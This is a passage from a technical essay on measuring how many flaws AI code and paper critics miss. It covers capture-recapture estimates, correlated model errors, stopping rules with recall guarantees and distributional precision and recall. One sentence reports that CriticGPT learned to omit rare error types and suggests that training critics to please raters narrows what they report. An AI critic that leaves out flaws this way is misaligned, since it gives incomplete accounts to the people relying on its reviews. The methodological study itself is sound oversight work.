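The formula estimates a total of about 102 errors, but the true total was 150. Chapman's correction gives the same estimate, with a 95% interval of about 88 to 115, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Because the estimated total is too low, the estimated recall is too high, at 55% instead of 37% for Claude and 63% instead of 43% for GPT-5.4. The formula also implies that 17 errors remained unseen, but there were 65.

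Comparing two sessions with the same model would have been even more misleading. On average, two Claude sessions shared 52% of their combined finds. If two sessions with this overlap found equally many errors, each would have caught about 69% of the other's finds. The formula would therefore estimate recall at about 69%, although the average session caught only 27% of the planted errors. Overlap between different models was lower, at 37% to 46%, but Song notes that differences in how many errors the models found could also explain this.

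These figures depend on an automatic matcher that nobody checked by hand. It could credit a comment for pointing to the right line even if the comment described a different problem. It may also have undercounted the flaws Claude found, because two-thirds of Claude's reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean. The figures are therefore rough, but the formula's error is large.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that models tend to miss the same errors. They planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and had six models look for them using the same review software, which checks a paper one passage at a time. The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors, and the weakest caught 33.0%. Together, the six caught 83.3%, but they would have caught about 99% if their misses had been independent.

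Litvak and Nguyen et al. both present the gain from combining models as good news, since it helps find more flaws. For estimating how many flaws remain, it matters more that the gain is smaller than it would be if the models missed flaws independently. We can't tell from these results whether models miss the same errors because those errors are hard for any reviewer or because the models had similar training. Either cause makes the two-reviewer formula underestimate the total number of flaws.

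### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured shared mistakes on multiple-choice tests, comparing 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both answered a question wrong, nearly all pairs chose the same wrong answer more often than chance. On the second leaderboard, models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, as Song notes. Errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models with shared characteristics. If this applies to critique, using more accurate critics may make their overlap a less reliable guide to how many flaws they all missed.

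The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even higher agreement. On a test of Colombian law, models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models, because a question can have one especially tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this. For each question, it calculates how often other models agree when they are wrong and uses that rate to predict how often a given pair should agree. Agreement beyond the prediction is better evidence that the two models share a weakness.

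None of these tests measures exactly whether two critics tend to miss the same flaws, which is what capture-recapture depends on. Two critics can miss the same flaw for different reasons. A multiple-choice test also makes shared blind spots look rarer than they may be in open-ended review, because a model can guess the right answer. For 98.4% of the questions on the Colombian test, at least one model was right. The planted-error studies are therefore more relevant, though there are few of them.

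### When the estimate is a lower bound

Reviewers usually find the same flaws easy to spot, so capture-recapture often underestimates the total number of flaws and overestimates a critic's recall. The method is therefore more useful for rejecting a critic than for approving one. If a company needs 90% recall and a critic's estimated recall is 60%, the critic is probably not good enough. An estimate of 95% would be much weaker evidence that the critic is good enough, because its true recall could still be below 90%.

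This reading fails when reviewers specialize. In the earlier example of 1,000 flaws of two types, the critic and the human reviewers had opposite strengths. Each found 500 flaws, but they had only 160 in common, so the formula would give 500 × 500/160, or about 1,560 flaws. A review service that assigns each agent a different class of problem, as Anthropic's does, shouldn't estimate hidden flaws from the overlap between those agents. Paina and colleagues' results suggest that real human and AI reviewers may also differ enough to cause an overestimate.

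False reports and overlooked matches also raise the estimate, and chance can too when the overlap is small. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out, so a plausible estimate isn't evidence that the assumptions hold.

Evaluators could test how much the formula underestimates the total by running the same critics on planted flaws. In Song's data, the true total was about 1.5 times the estimate. The same ratio for the two critics in the running example would mean about 1,100 flawed changes instead of 750, and the original critic's recall would be 55% instead of 80%. But Briand and colleagues got poor results from a similar correction, so these figures are probably more useful as a warning about how large the error could be than as a better estimate.

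A critic's recall can't be higher than its share of all the flaws that anyone has found and confirmed, even if the reviewers aren't independent or some flaws are harder to find than others. The two critics in the running example found 696 different flawed changes (600 + 480 − 384), so the original critic's item-level recall is at most 600/696, or 86%. Each additional flawed change that another reviewer finds lowers this limit, even if the reviewers share many blind spots.

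## Deciding when to stop looking for more flaws

After running a critic once, people can run it again, change its instructions, give it smaller pieces of work or add a second critic. Each round may reveal more flaws, but someone has to check the reports it produces, so people eventually have to decide that the search has found enough.

Lawyers and medical researchers must also decide when to stop searching large document collections. In a common form of technology-assisted review, a model ranks the documents, people read a batch from the top, and the model learns from their decisions before ranking the rest again. A stopping rule determines when this cycle ends. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) explains that a stopping rule can fail by ending the search below its recall target or by making the search too expensive.

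A stopping rule can be a heuristic rule or a certification rule. Heuristic rules rely on patterns common in past searches, such as a falling rate of new finds. Certification rules use a random sample to guarantee, at a stated confidence level, that the search has met a recall target. Document reviewers use both, but applying either to AI critics is an adaptation.

### Stopping when finds become rare

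The simplest heuristic is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row, such as 50 or 200. Bron and colleagues tested this and other rules on 94 document collections, with 30 simulated searches of each. Stopping after 200 irrelevant documents in a row gave a recall of at least 95% in 89% of the searches and required reading 41% of the documents on average. But earlier studies found that such rules often gave low recall or saved little work.

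Another heuristic is to stop when a batch contains few relevant documents. If 10% of a batch is relevant, people read about ten documents for each find, and the next find will probably take at least as much reading. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) tested a rule that ends the search at the first batch of 200 with no more than 20 relevant documents. In 450 simulated searches with a recall goal of 90%, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 63 percentage points. Waiting for three more batches reduced it to 42 points, which is still far too large for the rule to be useful.

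Cormack and Grossman developed a more elaborate heuristic called the knee method. It uses the discovery curve, which shows how the number of relevant documents found grows as people read more documents. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. The program places the "knee" where the curve is farthest from a straight line between its start and the current point, then compares the slopes on either side:

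slope ratio = (finds before the knee / documents before the knee) ÷ ((finds after the knee + 1) / documents after the knee)

The search ends when people have read at least 1,000 documents and the slope ratio is at least

156 − min(finds so far, 150)

The required ratio is 6 once the search has found 150 relevant documents. It is much higher when the search has found fewer, because a chance gap between finds can then look like a knee. Suppose people find 170 relevant documents in the first 1,000 and 10 in the next 3,000. The slope ratio is 0.17 ÷ (11/3,000), or 46, which is above the required 6, so they can stop. If they instead find 55 and then 5, the ratio is 27.5, which is below the required 96, so they continue.

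Cormack and Grossman designed the method to reach 70% recall at least 95% of the time. In eight test collections, it reached that level in 93% to 100% of searches. It works less well when there are few relevant documents. In the simulations by Bron and colleagues, it ended only 34% of searches before people had read every document, probably because many of the collections contained fewer than 100 relevant documents.

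The budget method, also by Cormack and Grossman, adds a minimum amount of reading. Finding ten relevant documents by random sampling takes about 10C/R documents, where C is the size of the collection and R is the number of relevant documents in it. Nobody knows R, but it can't be smaller than the number found so far. The search can therefore end when the slope ratio is at least 6 and people have read at least

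10 × C / finds so far

The search also ends once people have read 75% of the collection. With 100 finds in a collection of 10,000, the minimum is 1,000 documents. In simulations by Bron and colleagues, this method reached at least 95% recall in 76% of searches, and people read 35% of the documents on average.

A company could draw a similar curve for a critic by plotting confirmed flaws against the number of reports people have checked. But Cormack and Grossman chose the thresholds using document searches, including 63 searches of a collection that lawyers had reviewed, so there is no reason to expect them to work for code or scientific papers.

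### Using Chao's estimator to stop

Bron and colleagues' own rule uses Chao's estimator to estimate how many relevant documents remain unseen. Four machine-learning models and a random sampler select documents for people to read. The search ends when the number of relevant documents found, divided by the estimated total, reaches the recall target. A cautious version uses the upper end of the total's 95% confidence interval instead of the best estimate.

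The results for a target of 95% recall were:

| Rule | Searches that reached 95% recall | Average recall | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao, best estimate | 10% | 84% | 23% |
| Chao, upper end of interval | 70% | 96% | 40% |
| Budget method | 76% | 97% | 35% |
| 200 irrelevant documents in a row | 89% | 98% | 41% |

The best estimate did badly because Chao's estimator tends to underestimate the total. The cautious version usually came close to the target, with an average error of about four percentage points. But it missed the target in 30% of searches, so its 95% interval doesn't give 95% confidence that a search has reached the recall target.

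The comparison is slightly unfair to Chao's estimator, because the other two rules used a more efficient search method that didn't have to provide data for an estimate. Still, the much simpler rule of stopping after 200 irrelevant documents reached the target more often with about the same amount of reading.

Other model-based rules need similar caution. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) uses the rate of finds to predict how many relevant documents remain, and users can choose a confidence level for the prediction. The paper explains that this level is not the share of searches that will reach the recall target. In its tests, that share was usually higher than the confidence level, but this is not guaranteed for other searches.

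### Why the curve can flatten while flaws remain

A flat discovery curve is weaker evidence that nothing remains to be found when it comes from a critic than when it comes from a document search. People who keep reading documents will eventually reach every relevant one, even if the model ranks it last, but a critic may never report some flaws, however many times it runs.

Suppose a set of code changes contains 100 serious flaws, of which a critic can recognize 64. In each run, it has an independent 50% chance of reporting each of those 64. On average, the runs produce:

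| Run | New flaws | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 16 | 48 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 |
| 4 | 4 | 60 |
| 5 | 2 | 62 |
| 6 | 1 | 63 |

The sixth run adds almost nothing because the critic has already found nearly every flaw it can detect. Stopping there would leave 36 flaws unfound, since recall is only 63%. If a second critic can detect half of those 36 and reports half of the ones it can detect in its first run, the total number of flaws found will rise by nine.

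In Litvak's test on psychology papers, rerunning the general models found no more of the planted errors, although some remained. Searching differently can help even with the same model. When Paina and colleagues split code repositories into small groups of files, recall rose about tenfold. So when reruns stop finding new flaws, it makes sense to try a different critic or a different way of dividing the work before concluding that few flaws remain.

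Asking the critic how likely it is that flaws remain isn't a reliable way to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues proposed a rule called Quant that adds up a model's predicted probabilities that each document is relevant, then uses the sums to estimate recall. It performed well overall but tended to stop too early on hard topics, because the model gave most of the remaining documents a low probability of being relevant. A critic would probably also stop too early when the remaining flaws are ones it can't recognize.

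The limitation applies to any method that uses only what the critic found. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on the selected items can't put a useful upper limit on what the selection missed without further assumptions. Those labels would be the same whether none or all of the excluded items were relevant.

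They also calculate the minimum amount of checking that a guarantee requires. Suppose the company in the running example wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 67 of the 8,800 passed changes contain a serious flaw. It also wants at least a 95% chance of succeeding if none of them does. Any valid method must then check at least 118 passed changes on average when none is flawed:

(1 − 0.05 − 0.05) × 8,800/67 = 118

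A simple random sample in which auditors find no flaws would need to include about 385 changes. A cleverer method could perhaps reduce that to a third, but not to zero. The calculation assumes auditors never make mistakes.

### Why stopping at the first success is biased

Certification rules start with a random sample of relevant documents, which avoids guessing from the discovery curve. People find these documents before the search begins and hide them from the searchers. The share of the sample that the search has found is an estimate of its recall.

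Lewis and colleagues show that the obvious rule, stopping as soon as this estimate reaches the target, is biased. They call it the Point Estimate Threshold (PET) rule. In their example, the target is 50% recall and the sample contains ten relevant documents. The search stops when it has found five of them, but its average recall at that point is only about 45%.

To see why, imagine all the relevant documents in a row, in the order in which the search would find them. The ten sampled documents fall at random places in this row and divide it into 11 gaps, which are equally long on average. There are five gaps before the fifth sampled document, so on average the search has covered 5/11 of the row, or 45%. In a large collection, average recall after finding the jth of r sampled documents is

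j / (r + 1)

The bias arises because the search always stops just after finding a sampled document. Between finds, true recall keeps rising while the estimate stays the same. The estimate is therefore highest relative to true recall right after a find, which is when the rule ends the search.

In this example, recall is below 50% in about 62% of searches, which is a bigger problem than the average shortfall of five percentage points. With a larger sample of 100, average recall rises to 49.5%, but about 54% of searches still fall short.

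Lewis and colleagues' first correction is the Quantile Point Estimate Threshold (QPET) rule. It uses a standard formula to estimate where in the row the search reaches its recall target, and it requires at most one more sampled document than the PET rule. With a sample of ten and a target of 80%, the PET rule stops after eight finds, at an average recall of 73%. QPET stops after nine, at an average of 82%, but individual searches still fall short of the target 38% of the time. Sometimes QPET requires no extra document. With a sample of 11, for example, both rules stop after nine finds, at an average recall of 75%.

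#### Repeating a test until it passes

A similar bias affects people who search until they think they are finished and then check a random sample of what remains. If the sample contains a relevant document, they search further and draw a new sample, stopping the first time a sample contains none. Lewis and colleagues describe this practice as common, but each new sample is another chance to pass by luck even if relevant documents remain.

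For example, if elusion is 1%, a random sample of 300 passed code changes has about a 5% chance of being clean. If the company reruns its critic, finds nothing new and draws another sample, it has another 5% chance. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one clean sample is about 40%, assuming the collection is so large that removing the flaws found in failed tests barely changes elusion. A company that reports only the last test would seem to have 95% confidence that elusion is below 1%.

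One solution, known as error spending, is to divide the permitted 5% error between a fixed number of tests. With five tests, each can have a 1% chance of passing wrongly. A clean sample must then contain 459 changes instead of 299 to show that elusion is below 1%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari mention both error spending and confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid whenever people decide to stop. The company has to choose its method before it sees the results.

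The company must also draw a fresh sample for each test. If auditors find a missed login flaw and the company changes the critic's instructions to catch such flaws, a second test on the same sample will probably overstate the improvement. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even a pass or fail result reveals something about the sample. The company can use the old sample to improve the critic, but not to certify the improved version.

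### A stopping rule with a recall guarantee

Lewis and colleagues' second correction, the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound (QBCB) rule, limits how often individual searches stop below their recall target. The user chooses a recall target t, a confidence level and a number r of relevant documents to sample at random. The rule then gives the number j of sampled documents that the search must find before it stops.

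The derivation uses the same imaginary row of documents:

1. The search has reached its target once it has covered the first t of the row, such as the first 80%.
2. Each sampled document has a probability t of being in that first part. The number of sampled documents there follows a binomial distribution with r trials and success probability t.
3. The search stops too early only if it finds the jth sampled document before it has covered the first part. For that to happen, at least j of the r sampled documents must be in the first part.
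4. For 95% confidence, the rule uses the smallest j for which this has a probability of at most 5%:

P(Binomial(r, t) ≥ j) ≤ 0.05

Suppose the target is 80% and the sample contains 14 documents. The chance that all 14 are in the first 80% of the row is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, so stopping once all 14 are found gives at least 95% confidence. With 13 documents, the chance is 5.5%, so 14 is the smallest usable sample. With larger samples, the search can stop before finding every document: after 28 of 30, where the chance that at least 28 are in the first 80% is 4.4%, or after 45 of 50, where the corresponding chance is 4.8%.

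| Relevant documents in the sample | Stop after finding | Average recall when the search stops |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

People can check the sample as often as they like without invalidating the guarantee, because they choose j before the search begins and the calculation accounts for the randomness in when the search finds the jth document. The guarantee also holds no matter how quickly relevant documents become rare.

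The binomial formula treats the collection as much larger than the sample. For targets above 50%, it never gives a smaller j than the exact formula, so any error is on the safe side.

The Target rule, which Cormack and Grossman proposed earlier, is a special case. People draw random documents until they have ten relevant ones, and the search continues until it has found all ten. Cormack and Grossman proved that this gives at least 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues calculate that ten documents guarantee slightly more than 74%, and nine would be enough for 70%. In the simulations by Bron and colleagues, the Target rule reached 70% recall in 97% of searches, which fits the theory.

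A rule that requires people to find every sampled document before stopping is very sensitive to labeling mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly marks an irrelevant document as relevant, the model may rank it near the bottom, and people may have to read nearly the whole collection to reach it. Allowing two of 30 or five of 50 sampled documents to remain unfound makes the search less dependent on a single label.

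### Why a larger sample can reduce the total cost

A larger QBCB sample usually lets the search stop sooner. The guarantee is the same in every row of the table, 80% recall with 95% confidence. With a sample of 14, the search has to continue until it finds all 14. The last relevant documents are often far apart, so going from 83% to 93% recall can take a lot of reading.

Lewis and colleagues simulated searches for nine news topics in a collection of about 161,000 articles. They drew 100 random samples of each size, with a target of 80% recall at 95% confidence, and counted the total number of articles people would have to read for the sample and the search. For one topic, the worst search with a sample of 14 relevant articles required reading 152,324 articles, almost the entire collection. The worst-case total for that topic was lowest with a sample of 129. For another topic, the worst-case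 total was 14 times as high with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30. Larger samples also reduced the median total for two of the nine topics.

News about Algeria was an exception. Only about 0.24% of the articles were relevant, so people had to read about 410 irrelevant articles for each relevant one in the random sample. The search was easy and found every relevant article within 6,400 articles. A larger sample could save little extra reading in the search, so the smallest sample required the least reading overall.

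Slightly increasing the sample size can also create more work without any benefit. The search has to find all 14 documents in a sample of 14 and all 21 in a sample of 21, so people who collect the larger sample do more work and then usually have to search for longer too. With a sample of 22, the search can stop with one document still unfound. Similarly, a sample of 30 is better than one of 29, because both require finding 28 documents.

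### Applying the rule to critics

The QBCB rule can be adapted to critics because it doesn't matter how the searchers choose what to look at. They can rerun one critic, switch to another or have people read some of the items themselves. Counting flawed items is simpler than counting individual flaws, since several flaws in the same item may be easy or hard for similar reasons. The procedure for the 10,000 code changes would be:

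1. Auditors check randomly chosen changes, without seeing any critic's output, until they have found 50 that contain a serious flaw.
2. The company sets a target of 80% item-level recall with 95% confidence, which means that the search must rediscover 45 of the 50.
3. It runs the critic on all 10,000 changes, and people check the reports.
4. After each run, someone who isn't involved in choosing or instructing the critics counts how many of the 50 the search has found. A change counts only if a critic reported a real serious flaw in it.
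5. The search can stop when the count reaches 45. Otherwise, the company tries another run, another set of instructions or another critic.

Suppose the first run finds 36 of the 50 flaws, a second run raises the total to 38, and a different critic raises it to 46. The company can stop and report a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence. It shouldn't report 92% (46/50) as if it had planned to stop there. This recall is for the whole search, not for either critic alone.

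The people choosing the next step should learn only whether to continue. If they know the search has missed four sampled flaws in payment code, they may write instructions aimed at those four. Recall on the sample would then rise faster than recall on all the flawed changes, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

#### What the sample has to represent

The guarantee covers only the kinds of flaw from which the company drew its sample. A test with fifty planted flaws can show that the critics find at least 80% of flaws planted in the same way, but it provides no guarantee about natural flaws. Likewise, a guarantee based on bugs reported by users covers only the kinds that users report.

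A random audit comes closest to a sample of all real flaws, but it includes only flaws that auditors can find. If auditors find 60% of flawed changes and the search finds 80% of those, overall recall could be as low as 48%. It would be that low if the critics missed every flawed change that the auditors missed. The true figure is probably higher, but we can't work out how much higher from the QBCB guarantee.

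The sample also cannot include flaws chosen because a critic reported them. The same critic would find these flaws again more easily than average ones, so the search would reach 45 too soon.

#### When the critics can't reach the target

Document reviewers can always keep searching until they have read everything, but a company using AI critics may never be allowed to stop. If its critics can recognize only 64% of the flawed changes, they will find about 32 of the 50 sampled ones and have practically no chance of reaching the 45 needed to stop, however often they run. The QBCB rule then keeps the company from mistaking the flat curve for high recall.

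A small sample can also block a critic that is good enough. Suppose that after many runs a critic finds 90% of the flawed changes and can't find any more. This is well above the 80% target, but the critic may still have missed too many of the sampled changes:

| Flawed changes in the sample | Finds required | Random changes to audit | Chance that the company can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 200 | 23% |
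| 30 | 28 | 440 | 41% |
| 50 | 45 | 730 | 62% |
| 158 | 135 | 2,300 | 97% |

The audit figures assume that 6.9% of all changes are flawed, as in the running example at 1% elusion, and that auditors find every flaw. At 50 minutes per change, collecting a sample of 14 flawed changes would take about 170 hours, and a sample of 50 about 610. Additional critic runs may cost much less than this auditing, so a larger sample may not bring the savings that Lewis and colleagues found in document review. A better reason to use a large sample is that it gives a critic with a recall ceiling a fair chance of passing.

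If the critics stop making progress, people can read the changes the critics passed, beginning with those that look riskiest. This makes the search more like ordinary document review, and the guarantee still applies as long as people choose the order without using the sample. This may take a lot of work, because the remaining flaws are the ones the critics couldn't find.

The company could also drop the target and report what it achieved. If it decided in advance to do six runs, and they found 34 of the 50 sampled changes, it could say with 95% confidence that recall is at least 55%. It couldn't make the same claim if it had kept adding runs until the result looked acceptable.

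### Stopping when another run isn't worth its cost

A recall target isn't always a good reason to keep searching. In *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) point out that the QBCB rule ignores the cost of reaching the target. They propose continuing only while the expected benefit of more information exceeds the cost of getting it. A patent examiner, for example, needs only one document that describes the same invention to reject an application, so searching until they had found 80% of such documents would waste time.

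In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, their rules generally did better than recall-based rules once they counted the cost of reading and the consequences of wrong decisions. Those results depend on the costs and benefits they assumed. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) similarly argues that a recall target can force people to keep screening studies when more evidence wouldn't change the answer.

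Similar reasoning applies to critics. If one serious flaw is enough to reject a code change and have someone rewrite it from scratch, the critic doesn't need to find the others.

For a change in which the critic has found nothing, the company can compare the expected saving from another run with its cost:

expected saving = chance that a serious flaw remains × chance that another run finds it × cost of releasing it

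Suppose there is a 5% chance that a serious flaw remains, another run of the critic would have a 20% chance of finding it, and releasing it would cause 600 minutes of work. The expected saving from another run is six minutes (0.05 × 0.20 × 600). If people would spend an average of ten minutes checking the new reports, another run isn't worthwhile. For a payment system in which the flaw would cause 6,000 minutes of work, the expected saving is an hour, so another run is worthwhile.

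The company has to estimate both probabilities. It can get the first from an audit of passed changes. The second is harder to estimate because it depends on whether the critic can recognize the flaws that remain. If the company estimates the second probability from the critic's success on easier flaws, it will pay for runs that find nothing.

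## Using precision and recall metrics built for generative models

Rerunning a critic doesn't help with kinds of flaw that it never reports. Similarly, an image generator can produce realistic pictures but leave out much of the variety in its training data, for instance by drawing only a few of the ten digits. To detect this, researchers compare generated samples with real ones. Precision measures how realistic the generated samples are, and recall measures how much of the real variety they cover.

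These metrics are well established for image generators, and researchers have also tried them on text from language models. Adapting them to critics means replacing the real samples with a reference set of flaw descriptions and the generated samples with the critic's comments. A clearer name for these versions is distributional precision and recall, because they compare two distributions and don't check whether any particular comment is correct.

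### Comparing two mixes of flaws

Suppose a reference set contains 100 serious flaws: 40 logic errors, 30 security holes, 20 missing features and 10 data-loss bugs. A critic comments only on logic errors and security holes. The simplest distributional measures depend only on which kinds occur at all, which statisticians call the support of a distribution:

- Support-level precision is the share of the critic's comments whose kind occurs in the reference set, here 100%.
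- Support-level recall is the share of reference flaws whose kind occurs among the comments, here 70%.

A critic that found only 4 of the 40 logic errors and 3 of the 30 security holes would also score 70%, although its ordinary recall would be 7%. The 70% is an upper limit on the critic's recall for the reference set, because the critic can't have found any of the other 30 flaws.

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, introduced a measure that also takes account of proportions. Suppose the critic's comments concern logic errors and security holes in a ratio of 4 to 1, while the ratio in the reference set is 4 to 3. This mismatch can be described as too many comments about logic errors, which is a loss of precision, or too few about security holes, which is a loss of recall. Sajjadi and colleagues draw a curve that shows the whole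 range between these two descriptions.

Write P for the mix of kinds in the reference set and Q for the mix in the critic's comments. The critic has precision α at recall β if both mixes contain a common part μ in these shares:

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P

Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

Here ν_P is what the critic misses and ν_Q is what it reports in excess. The best available pairs come from varying a positive number λ:

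α(λ) = sum over all kinds of min(λ × P, Q)

β(λ) = α(λ)/λ

For this critic, three points on the curve are:

| λ | Logic errors to security holes in the common part | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4 to 3 | 47% | 70% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, all the critic's comments count, but only 40 logic errors and 10 security holes from the reference set fit the comments' 4 to 1 ratio of logic errors to security holes, so recall is 50%. In the first row, all 70 reference flaws of these two kinds count, but their ratio is 4 to 3, so only about 27 of the critic's comments on logic errors can count alongside its 20 on security holes, and precision is 47%. In the middle row, precision and recall both equal one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

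All points on the curve describe the same critic and the same comments, so the curve does not show the trade-off set by a critic's reporting threshold, though it looks similar. The curve also does not depend on how many flaws the critic found. If the comments had a ratio of 4 to 3, it would reach 100% precision at 70% recall whether the critic had found 7 flaws or 70.

The two ends of the curve are the support-level values, which most later metrics try to estimate. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* that both values can be 100% even when the distributions are very different. For example, a critic that wrote 97 comments about logic errors and one about each of the other kinds would get a perfect score on both.

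### Using distances instead of labels

To make this comparison, someone has to sort every flaw and comment by kind. Image researchers often compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a sample, so that similar samples have similar numbers. Sajjadi and colleagues grouped the embeddings of real and generated samples into 20 clusters, then compared the number of real and generated samples in each cluster.

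One test used an image collection with ten classes, five of which formed the reference set. Adding classes to the other set one at a time raised recall until that set contained the same five, and then lowered precision. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a popular single-number metric, gave similar scores for four classes and six, so it couldn't distinguish a missing class from an extra one. The method also worked on sentences about five topics, giving lower recall when topics were missing.

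Clustering can give misleading precision scores when the generated samples are very similar. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) compared four versions of a face generator in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. The clustering method gave the lowest precision to the version whose faces were realistic but very similar. They suspect that these faces crowded into clusters that contained no real faces. The same problem could arise with a critic that words all its comments alike.

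Their own method draws a ball around each sample, just large enough to reach its kth nearest neighbor in the same set. Together, the balls around the real samples approximate the region where real samples occur, and the balls around the generated samples approximate the region where generated samples occur. For a critic, let x₁ to x_N be the reference flaws, y₁ to y_M the comments, and B(x) the ball around x. The indicator 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

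precision = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[yⱼ is in at least one B(xᵢ)]

recall = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[xᵢ is in at least one B(yⱼ)]

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used k = 3 and 50,000 images in each set. A higher k makes the balls larger and raises both scores.

The balls can become far too large when samples are scattered. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with reference flaws at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and comments at 7, 15 and 30. With k = 1, the ball around the comment at 7 reaches the nearest other comment, at 15, so it extends from −1 to 15. All four reference flaws are inside it, so recall is 100%, although no comment is close to most of them. A critic that wrote a few scattered comments could therefore seem to cover flaws it had never described. Unusual reference flaws can inflate precision in the same way.

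Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, replaced precision with density and recall with coverage, which use only the balls around the real samples:

density = (1/kM) Σⱼ Σᵢ 1[yⱼ is in B(xᵢ)]

coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[B(xᵢ) contains at least one yⱼ]

In the example, the balls around the reference flaws have a radius of 1 and contain no comments, so coverage is zero. When density is calculated, a comment earns only 1/k credit for each ball it falls in, so one unusual reference flaw matters less. Density can exceed 100% when many comments fall where reference flaws are crowded together.

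Another advantage is that the expected scores of a perfect generator are known. Its density averages 100%. When the real and generated sets are large and equal in size, its coverage averages 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or about 97% with k = 5. A real sample is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbors from the two sets combined are all real, which has probability 1/2ᵏ because each neighbor is equally likely to be real or generated.

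### Results on text from language models

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) applied the nearest-neighbor version to text in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. They embedded 4,000 texts from each source with the language model GPT-2 Large, simplified the embeddings statistically and used k = 4. In a test with Llama 2, the scores stopped changing much at about 3,000 texts. Few companies have that many confirmed serious flaws, so scores for critics would probably be less stable.

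One of their tests resembles the problem of a critic missing some kinds of flaw. The reference set contained news articles about world affairs and sport. One comparison set covered only world affairs, and another covered both topics plus business and science. MAUVE, which summarizes the difference between two sets of texts in one number, gave the two comparison sets almost the same score. Precision and recall showed that the narrower set lacked variety and that the broader one included material unlike the reference set.

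They also compared models trained only to continue text with versions further trained to follow instructions or satisfy human raters. On web text, the further-trained versions had higher precision and lower recall. Larger models had higher recall. These models are now old, but the result suggests that training a critic to write comments people like could make it report a narrower range of flaws. CriticGPT's developers saw something similar when the model learned to omit error types that were rare in its training data.

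The same method can compare two models without a human reference set. Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 99% and a recall of 83% when the creative writing of Llama 2 70B Chat was the reference. Almost all of Mistral's texts resembled Llama's, but they covered only part of Llama's range. A company could use the method to compare a new version of its critic with the old one.

Le Bronnec and colleagues found that precision tended to rise with quality ratings and recall with diversity ratings. But they used ratings from GPT-3.5 rather than people, and they acknowledge that the choice of embedding may affect the results.

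### Why the scores don't measure a critic's recall

Distributional precision gives credit to comments that resemble real flaws, even if the comments are false. In the running example of 10,000 code changes, half of the critic's 1,200 flags were wrong. If the wrong flags were worded like correct ones, distributional precision could still be close to 100%.

A critic can also match the overall mix of flaws while attaching them to the wrong items. Suppose 100 code changes each contain one flaw, in the proportions of the reference set above. A critic writes one comment per change and reports each kind of flaw in the right proportion, but assigns the comments to changes at random. Distributional precision and recall are both 100%, yet on average only 30 comments name the right kind of flaw for their change (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30%), and even those may not describe the actual flaw.

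To measure recall, evaluators therefore have to compare comments and flaws item by item. Requiring each comment to be close to a known flaw in the same code change amounts to ordinary flaw-level recall with embedding distance as the matcher. A person or a language model that reads both descriptions would probably match them more accurately. The distributional metrics are more useful when the comments and the known flaws come from different items, as when a company compares this month's comments with the flaws auditors found last year.

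Another limitation is that every reference flaw has equal weight. A critic that covers everything except the data-loss bugs has a support-level recall of 90%. If each data-loss bug does ten times as much harm as any other flaw, evaluators could give it a weight of 10:

weighted recall = (40 + 30 + 20)/(40 + 30 + 20 + 10 × 10) = 90/190 = 47%

This weighting is an adaptation, and people have to choose the weights before they see the critic's comments.

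As with reweighting planted flaws by type, no choice of weights can account for kinds of flaw missing from the reference set. A better critic that reported such flaws would score lower on distributional precision, because its comments on them would resemble nothing in the reference set.

### Outliers, embeddings and high dimensions

The metrics also have technical problems even when used as their designers intended. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *TopP&R*, warn that mislabeled or corrupted data in the reference set can make the region of real samples seem larger than it is. They estimate how densely samples occur and keep only the regions where the density is high enough to be statistically significant. This makes sense for a collection of photographs with some corrupted files, but for critics it could remove rare but genuine flaws, which may matter most.

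The embedding determines which samples count as similar. Naeem and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary photographs behaved unexpectedly on handwritten digits and pictures of sounds, while untrained networks with random weights gave more sensible results. An embedding of flaw descriptions might reflect the subject more than the flaw, placing "the login page accepts an expired password" close to "the login page displays the wrong logo", although only the first is a security hole.

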